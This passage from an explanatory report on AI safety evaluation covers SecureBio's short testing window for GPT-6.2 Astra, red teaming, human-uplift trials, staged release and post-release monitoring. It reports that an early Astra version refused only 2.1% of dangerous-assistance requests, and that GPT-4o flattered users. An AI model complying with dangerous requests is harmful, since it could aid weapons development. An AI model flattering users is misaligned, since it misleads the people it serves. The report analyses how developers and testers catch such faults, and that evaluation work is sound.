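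The same document has a new section called "Impressions", with outputs collected by staff who had tried the model. Anthropic explains that formal evaluations often fail to capture the subtler parts of a model's character. The section gives readers some of the kind of evidence that OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o. But employees chose the examples because they were striking, revealing or amusing, so the examples are weak evidence of how the model usually behaves.

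Outside review remained optional for some later decisions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events up to 15 July. A trust that oversees the company could ask for an external review of the report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Three weeks to test Astra

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, had just over three weeks between first getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its release:

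| Date (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access | 0 |
| 30 October | SecureBio reports its first findings | 4 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions that are candidates for launch | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report | 18 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model | 22 |

OpenAI uses separate programs to block dangerous requests and also trains its models to refuse them. SecureBio tested an early version of Astra without the separate programs and found that it refused only 2.1% of the requests in one test of dangerous assistance. Earlier models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that also refused every request. Versions with all the protections had blocked the requests throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of defence.

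The schedule left seven days to test the launch candidates and four days for OpenAI to act on the final report. SecureBio could test the model quickly because it had prepared its question sets beforehand and could run them automatically. Its virologists also questioned the model by hand, which is harder to speed up.

Sottiaux said OpenAI was still making substantial changes three to four days before launch, on about 13 or 14 November, which is around when SecureBio submitted its final report. He was talking about reviewers' complaints, and the changes may not have affected safety. But if they altered the model, the outside testers' last results are for a slightly different version from the one released. Arena had a similar problem with Llama 4, when voters rated a version that the public couldn't download.

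### Expert attacks and trials with participants

In red teaming, specialists try to make a model misbehave. They may find a weakness that no benchmark covers, and one clear example is enough to prove that it exists. If they find nothing, the model may be safe, or they may have needed more time.

Red teaming also usually stops once the model has produced something harmful. That doesn't show whether the output would help anyone, since it might be wrong, unusable or easy to find online. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers should measure how much a model increases what people can do. Like Reiter, they want people to take part in evaluations as users and not only as judges.

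They propose comparing three results on the same task: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The main measure is

*U* = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

If 2% of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 10% do so with the model, *U* is 5. Testing the model alone shows whether the people contributed anything or just passed on its answer. For dangerous abilities, researchers have to use harmless tasks that require similar skills, and they need evidence that success on those tasks predicts success on the dangerous ones.

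Such trials need many participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting an effect large enough to matter, since missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. By the usual formula, detecting a rise from 2% to 10% would then take roughly 220 people in each group, compared with about 130 at the more common standard of 80%. Planning, running and analysing a large trial can take months, while frontier models change from week to week.

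Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to work out how *U* changes with a model's benchmark scores. Developers could then forecast *U* for each new model and run a trial only as a spot check or when the forecast is worrying. This would save much time, but it has the same weakness as a judge validated on older models. The most important forecasts concern models more capable than any in the earlier trials, and saturated benchmarks would barely distinguish those models. Vaccaro and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the trials so far were too small or lacked a proper comparison group, which makes them a poor basis for forecasting.

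### Delay, staged release and monitoring

A developer can get more human judgement by delaying a model's release. The delay could be shorter than a developer might expect from the cost of expert grading. For example, the 690 expert hours needed to add a model to EuroExec would take its 47 experts about two days of full-time work. Finding the experts and writing the tasks takes far longer, but a developer can do both before the model is ready. Trials with participants are harder to shorten, because people need time to learn to do a difficult task with a model.

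Delay also has drawbacks. Customers wait longer for a better model, which may also be safer than the one they are using, and competitors may release theirs first. The extra time is wasted if nobody knows what to look for. OpenAI's testers had already raised doubts about GPT-4o, so the company needed to investigate those doubts more than it needed another week of the same tests. It also makes little sense to wait for expert opinions on a model and then change it. Developers could at least stop making changes before the last round of testing, and repeat the most important tests after any urgent fix.

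Staged release, in which some users get the model before others, can reveal faults that are too rare for testers to find. If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 conversations, testers need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hundred testers who each had 30 conversations a day would need ten days. A company that gave the model to 100,000 users could reach 30,000 conversations on the first day.

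A staged release helps only if somebody recognises the fault. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and it went well because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers. Experts reading a sample of the conversations, with the users' permission, might have noticed the flattery. The rollout then took only two days, which left little time to learn from the first users before everyone had the new version.

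Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview much more gradually. It reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use, which began on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later it announced that only selected partners would get access, to help them find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic restricted access mainly because the model was skilled at attacking computer systems, not because human evaluations were lacking, but the restriction also gave the company time to learn from real use. These early users could not reveal every kind of problem, because security professionals use a model very differently from someone seeking personal advice.

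Monitoring after release provides the most realistic evidence. It allowed OpenAI to recognise the problem with GPT-4o within about three days of starting the rollout. The company says it watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback, but doesn't say which of these convinced it. Users' written complaints may have helped because, unlike a thumbs-down, they can explain what is wrong.

This works best when the developer can undo the release and the harm in the meantime is limited. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because the model ran on its own computers, but a company can't recall a model that people have downloaded. No company can take back advice that someone has already followed. For severe risks, such as help with weapons, the checks have to come before release, even if they take longer than the developer would like. METR could draw some reassurance about Opus 4.6 from months of uneventful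 public use, but if the 16 employees had been wrong, everyone would have found out during those months, when the model was already in public use.
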